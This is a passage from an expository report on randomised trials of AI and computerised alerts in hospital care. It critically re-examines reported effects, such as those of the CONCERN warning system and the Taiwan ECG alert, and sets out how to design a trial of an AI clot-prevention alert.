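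An alert can benefit patients more directly when doctors already know what to do and only need to do it faster. In a trial of 43,234 patients, a neural network was used to detect the ECG pattern of heart attacks that require urgent opening of an artery. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that emergency patients in the alert group had the artery opened a median of 82 minutes after arrival, compared with 96 minutes in the control group.

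Software can also search old test results. Mass General Brigham's *Clinical Trial Unearths Hidden Hypertension with Automated Searches of Health Records* (2025) describes the NOTIFY-LVH trial, which used natural language processing to search the text of echocardiogram reports for thickened heart muscle, a common result of high blood pressure. The software found 648 such patients who had no previously known heart muscle problem and were not being treated for high blood pressure. The investigators randomised them individually. For half of them, a coordinator told the patient's doctor about the finding and offered to arrange 24-hour blood pressure monitoring or a cardiology visit.

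Doctors newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 15.6% of the intervention group and 4.0% of the control group, and prescribed drugs for it to 16.3% and 5.0%. That is about 37 extra patients prescribed drugs, or one for every nine patients whose doctors got the message. The hospital group announced that doctors were almost four times as likely to diagnose and to prescribe, but the ratio for prescriptions was 3.3.

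The trial measured the effect of telling doctors about patients the software had picked out. It provides little evidence of how good the software was, because the software had selected the patients in both groups. The investigators had a person notify doctors to avoid adding to their alerts, so an automatic pop-up might be less effective. The reported results cover diagnoses and prescriptions, but not whether patients' blood pressure fell.

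In the LungIMPACT trial, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue for British radiologists. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found that this did not significantly speed up the path to a lung cancer diagnosis. They advise against using AI in this way for X-rays requested by primary care.

### Deaths after a warning from an electrocardiogram

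Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a neural network that used ECGs to predict which hospital patients in Taiwan would die. It warned the doctor when a patient's score was higher than 95% of those in earlier data. The trial covered 15,965 patients under 39 doctors, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* confirms that it randomised the patients individually.

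Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main outcome.

If the groups were equal in size, about 56 fewer patients died in the intervention group. Roughly 10% of patients, or 800 in each group, scored above the threshold, and most of the benefit was among them (hazard ratio 0.69). This is about one life saved for every 14 flagged patients. These figures are consistent only if about a quarter of the flagged patients in the control group died.

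The change in care that Lin and colleagues report is that flagged patients received intensive care more often. Suppose the alert brought intensive care to an extra 20% of them, or 160 people. If a quarter of those people would otherwise have died, intensive care could have prevented at most 40 deaths, not 56. To prevent 56, the alert must have brought intensive care to the sickest of the flagged patients, or also led to earlier tests and treatment. Both are possible, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths.

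The causes of death are also hard to explain. Cardiac deaths among flagged patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, or from about 19 people to 2. Few treatments prevent nine in ten deaths, and with such small numbers the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. The drop in cardiac deaths accounts for only about 17 of the 56 fewer deaths. The other 39 or so would have been from causes such as infection and cancer, which the network also predicted. A warning might lead a doctor to treat an infection sooner, but it is unlikely to prevent many cancer deaths within 90 days.

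The network's score may also have given doctors little new information. Of the features that the investigators compared with the score, age, heart rate and a standard early warning score correlated with it most closely, and doctors could already see all three.

The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so contamination may have hidden part of the benefit. But if intensive care beds were scarce, giving one to a flagged patient in the alert group could have left a control patient without one. The difference in deaths between the groups would then overstate the number of lives saved overall. Most likely, the alerts had a real but smaller benefit that chance enlarged, and the confidence interval includes a reduction of only 1%. Thirteen of the investigators may also profit from sales of the network outside Taiwan's military hospitals, which is another reason for others to replicate the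 trial.

### A score based on nurses' worries

CONCERN is an early warning system that looks for signs that nurses are worried. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient makes extra checks and writes extra comments, but colleagues rarely read them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The model learned from 217,166 hospital stays which patterns of charting came before a patient got worse. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt staff, who can open it to see the reasons for the score.

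Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. They had planned to compare results over time, but before starting they decided to randomise 74 wards and intensive care units, half of which displayed the icon. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

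| First bad event | Icon displayed (33,024 stays) | No icon (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |

Stays were also shorter. Rossetti and colleagues give the reduction as 11.2%, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 means 8.6%.

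A fall of more than a third in deaths would be remarkable for any treatment, and especially for a coloured icon. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected in the units with the icon, and about 100 more unexpected transfers to intensive care. If the extra transfers alone explain the fall in deaths, nearly every one must have saved a life. Staff may also have treated patients earlier on the ward, but the main results do not measure this.

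Another possible explanation is the way deaths were counted. The analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. If the icon led staff to transfer 100 patients who would otherwise have died on the ward, the table would show 100 fewer deaths even if all 100 died in intensive care. Some of the extra transfers were probably of this kind, but it is unlikely that all were.

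The death count also leaves out patients who died after developing sepsis. If 15% of the 3,039 patients with sepsis later died, that would be about 456 deaths, more than the 446 in the analysis. Counting all deaths would be a much better test of whether the icon saves lives.

The exclusions could also have biased the result. Rossetti and colleagues left out patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any bad event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, who would then drop out of the analysis. The investigators excluded 18,156 stays for all reasons combined, and an imbalance of 100 dying patients among them would be enough to produce the whole difference.

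By chance, the control group had 12 intensive care units and the intervention group had 9. The analysis adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but some of these units treat much sicker patients than others. Patients also moved between units, and each death was counted against the unit where the patient had spent most of their final shift. A patient could therefore spend a week on a ward with the icon, move to a control unit and count as a control death. The icon may well have helped, but these problems make the size of the benefit very uncertain.

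An earlier randomised trial of a simpler warning score had found no benefit. According to *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, Bailey and colleagues studied 19,116 patients in one American hospital and sent real-time alerts to the nurse manager. The alerts identified patients at high risk but did not reduce how many of them died or moved to intensive care. CONCERN, by contrast, shows its score to the whole team and gives earlier warning.

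CONCERN also shows how drift can arise. It was trained on charting from 2015 to 2019, and its accuracy depends on nurses continuing to write more when they are worried. AMIA, an American association for medical informatics, links the system to its own campaign to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation. If the campaign succeeds, nurses may stop writing some of the notes the model relies on.

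### Advice on diagnosis and treatment

RAPIDx AI gave specific help with suspected heart attacks rather than just a warning. A raised high-sensitivity troponin test result is hard to interpret because many conditions besides heart attacks, including kidney disease and sepsis, can also damage the heart. The software estimated the probability of a type 1 heart attack, which is caused by a ruptured plaque in an artery, and of alternative diagnoses. It also recommended treatment.

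The investigators randomised 12 emergency departments in South Australia, six to the software and six to usual care. The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected cardiac cause (European Society of Cardiology, 2024).

| | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within 6 months | 26.0% | 26.4% |
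| Angiography, if the software found no type 1 heart attack | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Statin, if the software found a type 1 heart attack | 82% | 68% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days, among patients sent home | 0.86% | 1.1% |

The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) reports a hazard ratio of 0.99 (interval 0.86 to 1.14) for the main outcome. The changes in care were too small to produce a much larger effect. About 42 extra patients received a statin. If statins prevented a quarter of these events within six months, those 42 patients would have had about 3 fewer, in a group that had 408. Avoiding about 53 angiograms would not be expected to prevent heart attacks. A reduction in invasive testing with no sign of harm is a useful result, though not the one the investigators had hoped for.

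Healio (2024) reports signs of benefit among all 14,131 patients who had a troponin test, of whom 9.4% had an event with the software and 10.4% without it. But the rates were almost equal in the main analysis, so the difference must come from the patients it left out, who had normal troponin or a cause outside the heart. Subtracting the published counts gives event rates for these patients of about 4.8% with the software and 6.1% without it. A tool for interpreting raised troponin should help them least, so differences between the two sets of six hospitals are a more likely explanation than the software.

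Medicom's *RAPIDxAI can AI augmented chest pain assessment improve cardiovascular outcomes* reports another favourable result, a hazard ratio of 0.81 (interval 0.66 to 0.99). The investigators obtained it by excluding 165 patients with the most obvious kind of heart attack and no longer counting readmissions. Because they had several patient groups and outcomes to choose from, a result with an interval ending so close to 1, which would mean no effect, could easily be due to chance.

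Language models can advise on almost any complaint. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to its record system. The model read what the clinician entered during a visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal with comments, where red meant a critical concern. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this system that randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

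The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the model. This reversal is possible because the groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the intervention group and 401 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. If patients did worse at the clinics that supplied most of the intervention group, a benefit would not show in the raw rates. The estimate favoured the model in 14 of the 16 clinics. Adjusting for the clinic is sensible, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on the adjustment and could still be due to chance.

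A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4%.

Agweyu and colleagues also conclude that the model improved the quality of care, because the panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly (odds ratios of about 1.7). But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the notes, so the ratings may partly measure how well GPT-4o writes. Measures that depended less on the wording of notes differed little between the groups. Clinicians used antibiotics correctly about as often in both, and the model did not improve the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell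 by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

The investigators planned to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for software that clinicians could ignore. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since it applies to one version of one model. OpenAI had released much stronger models before the paper appeared. A newer model might give better advice, but it could also make different mistakes or flag more patients, and clinicians might still follow only part of its advice.

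Clinicians may also stop using such a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, an advisory tool that combines several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled answers as appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

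Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds of using it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess late in a shift. Fatigue within a shift does not explain why use fell from week to week, unless shifts became longer, and novelty wearing off would explain that better. The comparison of the two units is also weak, because Yesil does not describe any randomisation and a single pair of units can differ in many ways.

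The table sets the main randomised trials side by side.

| Trial | Who received the message | What it randomised | Change in care | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | Primary care doctor | Care teams | Better-targeted heart scans | Not tested |
| NOTIFY-LVH | Patient's doctor | Patients | More blood pressure drugs | Not reported |
| Taiwan ECG alert | Hospital doctor | Patients | More intensive care | Fewer deaths |
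| CONCERN | Doctors and nurses | Hospital units | More transfers to intensive care | Fewer deaths as the first bad event |
| RAPIDx AI | Emergency staff | Hospitals | Fewer angiograms, more statins | No difference |
| Penda Health | Clinical officer | Clinical officers | Better notes, similar prescribing | No clear difference |

The two trials with fewer deaths tested the vaguest messages, which warned of danger without saying what to do. RAPIDx AI and the Penda model gave specific advice and had no clear effect on patients. One would expect specific advice to help more. General warnings might work because they reach the sickest patients, who have the most to gain, but the unexpected result is also a reason to check the large mortality effects in new trials before relying on them.

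### When deaths fall after a hospital switches an alert on

Many hospitals introduce AI alerts without testing them in a randomised trial. Nahass and colleagues studied one such alert in the RWJBarnabas hospital group. It automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports more calls to the team and fewer deaths.

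A study of this kind provides much stronger evidence for the rise in calls than for the fall in deaths. An alert that calls the team automatically will almost inevitably increase the number of calls, and few other changes would do so as directly. Deaths depend on many other things, above all on how ill the patients are. If 5% of a hospital's patients have a 30% risk of dying and the rest have a 0.5% risk, just under 2% will die overall. If the share of very ill patients then falls to 3.8%, perhaps because an epidemic ends or more people go to a hospice, deaths will fall by 18% with no change in anyone's care.

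Statistical adjustment can remove some of this difference, but only as far as the records capture how ill people were. Hospitals may also introduce an alert after an unusually bad year, in which case regression to the mean would lower the death rate anyway. In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) write that most earlier studies of warning scores were before-and-after comparisons, so other events at the same time could have distorted their results.

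*Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a study in which Evans and colleagues compared two wards of one hospital before and after introducing an automatic warning system. Deaths fell on one ward, which had older patients with more illnesses, but not on the other. A hospital that had tried the system only on the first ward would therefore have reported that it saved lives. Perhaps the system helped only the frailer patients, or perhaps something else changed on their ward.

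## How large the effects are across many trials

The clot alert in Bern had no effect, while the warfarin alert in Philadelphia cut repeat orders by 44 percentage points. A meta-analysis combines such results into one average, giving more weight to the more precise trials. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials, most of them randomised, with 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, the software raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients got that care, so about 45% would get it with typical software.

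Clinicians often don't use the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found an average uptake of 34.2% in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, according to results quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. If uptake was similar in Kwan's trials, and the software did nothing for the remaining patients, the gain where clinicians used it was about 17 points. This estimate is rough, because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, and those may be unusual.

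### Features linked to larger gains

Kwan and colleagues compared trials with and without each of 28 features. The table gives a selection.

| Feature | Trials with it | Extra gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Children's care | 9 | 14.7 (8.4 to 21.0) |
| Clinician had to acknowledge the message and record a reason | 20 | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Clinician could carry out the advice inside the tool | 58 | 4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
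| Aimed at too little care, not too much | 82 | 4.0 (0.1 to 7.9) |
| Interruptive | 55 | 3.2 (−0.4 to 6.7) |
| Designers considered alert fatigue | 17 | 1.7 (−3.5 to 6.8) |
| Designers consulted users | 7 | 0.1 (−7.3 to 7.5) |

The second row describes a hard stop, and the third describes an alert with an order attached. Both plausibly help, but nobody randomised these features, and trials that used a hard stop may have differed in other ways. With 28 comparisons, one or two would reach significance by chance. When Kwan and colleagues put the most promising features, including these two, into a single model, only children's care and a low starting rate of the recommended care remained significant. A low starting rate leaves more room to improve.

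### Why the average predicts a new alert poorly

Trial results can differ by chance or because the alerts really had different effects. Real differences are called heterogeneity and are usually measured by I², the percentage of variation between trials beyond what chance would produce. In Kwan's meta-analysis, I² was 76%, and it hardly changed after adjustment for children's care and starting rates. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 percentage points or more, up to 62 in a trial of screening teenagers for scoliosis (a curved spine).

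A hospital about to install an alert can roughly estimate the range of effects to expect. If the trials' results follow a bell curve centred on 5.8 points, with a quarter of them above 10, their standard deviation is about 6 points. If 76% of the variance reflects real differences rather than chance, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, and 95% of new alerts would have effects between 5 points worse and 16 points better than usual care. These limits are only illustrative, because the real distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of large gains. The published interval of 4.0 to 7.6 describes the average alone, so more trials would narrow it without making the next alert's effect more predictable.

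Kwan and colleagues accept that it is generally inadvisable to pool trials this different. They published the average partly to show how little guidance there is in the literature on when alerts work. A hospital would learn more from a few trials of a similar alert, in settings with a similar starting level of care, than from this average.

### Missing trials and missing results

Publication bias, in which trials with favourable results are more likely to be published, affects small trials most. Suppose 40% of patients get some treatment under usual care, and a trial has 200 patients in each group. The difference between the groups has to reach about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant. If journals accepted only significant results, every published trial of that size would report a change of at least about 10 points, even if the true gain were 3.

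In Kwan's meta-analysis, trials with fewer patients than the median reported gains 3.7 percentage points larger than the rest (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.3). Publication bias or closer attention from staff in small trials could explain this difference. Adjusting for children's care and starting rates reduced it to 2.4 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers can also publish a trial but emphasise its best result. When Kwan and colleagues recalculated the average using only the most favourable outcome from each trial, it rose from 5.8 to 8.5 points. They did this to find the best case, but the increase also indicates how much selective reporting could inflate an average.

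### Pooled trials of clot alerts

An average should be more useful when all the trials have the same aim. *Interventions for implementation of thromboprophylaxis in hospitalized patients* (Kahn, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) is a Cochrane systematic review of randomised trials of ways to increase clot prevention. Alerts raised the share of patients on any prophylaxis by 21 percentage points (interval 15 to 27) and on appropriate prophylaxis by 16 points (12 to 20). They cut the risk of a clot with symptoms by 36% (relative risk 0.64, interval 0.47 to 0.86).

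It is tempting to conclude that 16 more points of appropriate prophylaxis bring 36% fewer clots. But each figure comes from three trials, and only one trial, a pilot with 354 patients, contributed to both. The clot figure rests on these results:

| Trial | Who gave the alert | Clots with alert | Clots without | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2005 | Computer | 61 of 1,255 | 103 of 1,251 | 63% |
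| 25 hospitals, 2009 | Staff | 32 of 1,238 | 41 of 1,255 | 35% |
| Pilot, 2011 | Staff | 1 of 182 | 5 of 172 | 2% |

Sonderman and Wells cite the 36% as a result for decision-support tools, but two of the three trials used people instead of software. Most of the reduction comes from the Boston trial. Without it, the relative risk is 0.57, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.86, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. According to the review's text, leaving out Boston moves the estimate towards no effect, but its table shows the estimate moving away from it. In the other two trials combined, there were 33 clots among 1,420 patients with an alert and 46 among 1,427 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

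Kahn and colleagues also left out the trial of alerts before discharge because they classed its patients as outpatients. That trial found slightly more clots in the alert group. The classification is defensible because the extra treatment took place at home, but staff alerted hospital doctors while the patients were still on the ward. Adding the trial by the same statistical method changes the relative risk to about 0.76, with an interval of roughly 0.51 to 1.13, so the 36% figure depends on one decision about which trials to include. Kahn and colleagues rate the evidence on clots as low-certainty, and they had too few trials to test for publication bias.

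Their review also shows how I² can mislead. I² was 75% for any prophylaxis, although the two large trials found fairly similar gains of 19 and 25 percentage points. For clots it was only 15%, although the estimates ranged from a 21% reduction to an 81% reduction. The prophylaxis results were so precise that chance could not easily explain even a modest difference between trials, but there were so few clots that chance could explain almost any difference.

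Tsaftaridis and colleagues describe a later meta-analysis in which three non-randomised studies gave an odds ratio of 0.68 for clots. This is close to Kahn's figure, but because the studies were not randomised, changes in patients or in testing could have produced it.

### From doctors' behaviour to patients' outcomes

Thirty of Kwan's trials reported yes-or-no patient outcomes, such as reaching a blood pressure target, having a clot or dying. These outcomes improved by a median of 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. In the trials that measured blood pressure itself, the median change was a 1 mm Hg fall in diastolic pressure and a 1 mm Hg rise in systolic pressure, which looks like noise. An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, also found that care improved more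 often than patient outcomes did. Care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, and patient outcomes improved in 11 of 36.

The arithmetic behind the first section's clot example explains most of the gap. As a general formula:

change in outcome ≈ extra share treated × relative effect of treatment × baseline risk

Suppose an alert gets 10 more patients in every 100 onto prophylaxis, the drugs prevent 30% of clots, and 3% of patients would have a clot without them. The clot rate then falls by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points. The hospital prevents one clot for about every 1,100 patients the alert covers.

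To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomises patients individually needs about this many in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the clot rate from 3% to 2.91% would take roughly 550,000 patients in each group. Detecting the 10-point change in prescribing would take fewer than 400, whatever the starting rate. The table repeats the calculation for other alerts, again assuming that the drugs prevent 30% of clots.

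| Extra share treated | Baseline risk | Fall in clot rate | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 points (Kwan's average gain) | 3% | 0.05 points | about 1.7 million |
| 10 points | 3% | 0.09 points | about 550,000 |
| 10 points | 10% | 0.30 points | about 155,000 |
| 100 points | 3% | 0.90 points | about 4,800 |

A trial of an alert with the average effect on behaviour would need more patients in each group than all 122 of Kwan's trials had together. Even if an alert raised the share of patients given prophylaxis from zero to 100%, the trial would need to be nearly four times the size of the Boston trial. Both would need even more patients if they randomised clinics or hospitals instead of patients.

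The third row matters for AI. Kwan and colleagues' search ended in August 2019, before the main trials in the previous section reported, but they expected AI alerts to run into the same limit because those alerts also work through clinicians. This is a fair warning about the first term in the formula. A more accurate model could still raise the last term by finding patients at higher risk, so that each extra treatment does more good. But the hospital would then be treating a smaller group, so the total number of clots prevented might not rise.

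The formula also applies to harm. With the bleeding figures used earlier for the Boston trial, a rise of ten percentage points in prophylaxis would increase major bleeding by about 0.04 percentage points, or nearly one extra major bleed for every two clots prevented.

### Reading null results and large ones

A trial that finds no difference in outcomes often provides very little information. In the French programme of lectures, posters and decision support, the prophylaxis rate was 48.2% in the hospitals with the programme and 44.1% in the control hospitals, and 1.9% of patients in each group had a clot. By the formula, the extra prophylaxis should have prevented about 2 clots among the 8,359 patients in the programme, so one would expect equal clot rates whether or not the drugs work. *Multifaceted Intervention to Prevent Venous Thromboembolism*, the trial's report, notes that most studies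 of this kind are too small to assess clots or bleeding. A null result is informative only if its confidence interval excludes the benefit that the change in care could plausibly have brought.

A large effect on outcomes needs explaining for the same reason. If prophylaxis rose by 21 percentage points and the drugs prevent 30% of clots, Kahn's trials should have found about 7% fewer clots, but they found 36% fewer. The Boston trial, which supplied most of the data, has the same discrepancy. Investigators who report such an effect should be able to show that doctors identified the patients at highest risk or improved their care in other ways. Otherwise, chance or a difference between the groups is a more likely explanation.

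Because so few trials can measure outcomes well, it is reasonable to judge some alerts by what clinicians do, provided earlier trials have shown that the treatment helps the patients in question. Kwan and colleagues give vaccination as an example where even a small increase is worth having. This approach does not suit acute kidney injury, because no treatment is proven for it in general, and alerts that changed care did not improve patients' outcomes.

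Clot prevention lies somewhere in between. Kahn and colleagues call the evidence for prophylaxis in at-risk patients "irrefutable", but the benefit for medical patients, measured by symptomatic clots, is much less certain. Alerts also prompt treatment of patients whom doctors had left untreated, sometimes because of a bleeding risk that the software missed. These patients may benefit less than the volunteers in drug trials did, even though each would count as a success in a trial that measures prescriptions.

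## How to design a trial of an AI alert

A hypothetical group of eight hospitals has a machine-learning model that estimates each medical inpatient's risk of a blood clot. When the risk is high and the doctor has not ordered prophylaxis, an alert recommends it and includes an order for the doctor to sign. The hospitals have 48 medical wards and about 80 doctors on duty each day. Every three months they admit 10,000 medical patients who have no prophylaxis, and 1% of these patients get a clot. The group wants to know whether the alert is worth having.

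### Running the model in silence

The first step is a silent run, also called a silent or shadow trial, in which the software scores real patients as they arrive but shows nobody the result. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe a major gap in local evidence on how AI tools perform. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an American ethics board can usually approve a silent run through a faster review, but it must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

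The table gives invented results for three months of silent running at three thresholds. The last column assumes that doctors open each flagged patient's chart 20 times and that the alert appears each time.

| Threshold | Clots flagged, of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per clot flagged | Alerts per doctor per day, one per patient | Alerts per doctor per day, every chart opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
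| Low | 90 | 2,970 | 33 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Middle | 70 | 990 | 14 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| High | 40 | 198 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

At the middle threshold, the model correctly leaves 90% of the patients who will not have a clot unflagged. It still raises 14 false alarms for each clot it flags, because only 100 of the 10,000 patients will have one. The doctors' burden depends even more on how often the alert repeats than on the threshold.

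A silent run has to last long enough to include a fair number of clots. If the model flags 70% of them, the margin of error on that estimate is about 9 percentage points with 100 clots and 20 points with 20 clots.

The method of counting alerts also affects how accurate a model appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed a silent run in three hospitals near Boston. The model, made by the electronic health records company Epic, rescored every patient every 15 minutes. Counting each hospital stay once gave 6 false alerts for every true one and a C-statistic of 0.86. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours gave 24 false alerts for every true one and a C-statistic of 0.62. The first method leaves out false alerts early in the stay of a patient who later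 develops sepsis, although doctors would have had to deal with them.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the C-statistic fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that muting greatly reduced the same model's alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. During the silent run, testers should therefore apply whatever muting they plan to use later. A good way to present the results is the graph in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, which plots alerts per patient per day against the share of emergencies flagged, with a separate curve for each muting period.

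A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. In the four American health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. Even at those local thresholds, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case they caught within the next 12 hours.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Testers need a control group to find out what doctors will do when they see the alert, because a silent run cannot show this. What the control group receives determines what the trial measures.

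| What the control group gets | What the difference between the groups measures |
|---|---|
| No alert, with scores logged silently | The model, the message and the attached order together |
| The same message, triggered by a simple rule | The model's choice of patients |
| The same message for every patient without prophylaxis | Whether selecting patients works better than reminding doctors about all of them |

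If the testers compare the AI alert only with no alert, and prescribing rises, the AI may have contributed nothing. An alert triggered by the eight-item Boston score might have worked just as well. To isolate what the model adds, the testers should compare it with an alert triggered by that score, using a threshold that flags about as many patients as the model and the same wording, timing and attached order. The two groups then differ only in which patients set off the alert.

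Suppose the model and the rule each flag 1,060 patients. Of the 100 patients who will develop a clot, the model flags 70 and the rule flags 50. If either alert leads doctors to give prophylaxis to an extra 10% of flagged patients, and the drugs prevent 30% of clots, the model prevents 2.1 clots and the rule 1.5. But doctors may be readier to treat the patients flagged by the rule, because they have familiar risk factors, such as an earlier clot. If the rule's alerts led to prophylaxis for an extra 14%, it would prevent as many clots as the model. A trial is needed to measure how often doctors act on each alert, because the silent run can only show which tool is more accurate.

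Many patients add nothing to a comparison of two alert tools, because both tools flag them or neither does. If each tool flags 1,060 patients and 600 of these are flagged by both, each tool flags 460 that the other does not. The trial could randomise only those 920 patients to an alert or no alert, and compare how much the alert changes treatment in each set of 460.

### Whom to randomise and what to record

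To compare the model with the rule, the testers can randomise patients. Doctors see the same message whichever tool triggered it, so what they learn from patients in one group should have little effect on how they treat the other. Contamination is a greater danger when the comparison is with no alert, so randomising wards is safer. Three of the six wards in each hospital could get the alert, so that every hospital has its own control group. Patients move between wards, so the testers should count each one under the ward where the software first flagged them.

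If the alert raised prophylaxis among flagged patients from 20% to 30%, a trial at the middle threshold that randomised patients would need about 7 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Randomising wards would take about 8 weeks at an intracluster correlation of 0.01 and 17 weeks at 0.05, because of the design effect. Prescribing has to be the main outcome, since detecting a difference in clots would take far more patients than the hospitals have.

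The testers should be able to follow each patient from the flag to the treatment:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Flag | Time, score, model version and any missing data, in both groups |
| Display | Which clinicians saw the alert, and how often |
| Response | Accepted, postponed or overridden, with any reason |
| Order | Any prophylaxis ordered within 24 hours, from any screen, in both groups |
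| Treatment | Whether the patient received the first dose, and when, in both groups |
| Outcome | Clots, scans for clots, major bleeding and deaths, in both groups |

Counting orders from every screen, not just the alert, matters because doctors may dismiss an alert and then prescribe in the usual way, as many probably did in the Boston blood-pressure trial. Counting scans helps show whether doctors looked harder for clots in one group than in the other.

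### Watching for harm

The monitors of this trial should see each hospital's results separately, because the pooled figures in the kidney-alert trial hid an excess of deaths at two of the six hospitals. But checking eight hospitals four times each means 32 tests. If the alert is harmless and the tests are independent, a 5% threshold gives an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. A 0.5% threshold reduces that to 15%.

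The strict threshold would also miss many real increases in deaths. In three months each hospital would have about 66 flagged patients in each group. If 10% of them normally die, a doubling of the death rate would mean roughly 13 deaths instead of 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. A sensible plan would therefore have independent doctors read the patients' records after a moderate excess of deaths, and automatically switch off the alert at that hospital only after a large excess. Harm that staff can trace to the alert, like the blocked antibiotics in Philadelphia, should prompt action without waiting for a statistical test.

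Unlike the Philadelphia investigators, the testers should look for delays in both groups, such as operations and spinal taps that staff postponed because the patient had just received an anticoagulant. They could also measure how long all patients on the wards, including those never flagged, wait for a first dose of antibiotics or painkillers. Longer waits on the alert wards would suggest that the alert is displacing other care.

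### Updating the model during the trial

The simplest policy is to freeze the model until the trial ends. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) objects that a conventional trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Medical definitions can change too. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

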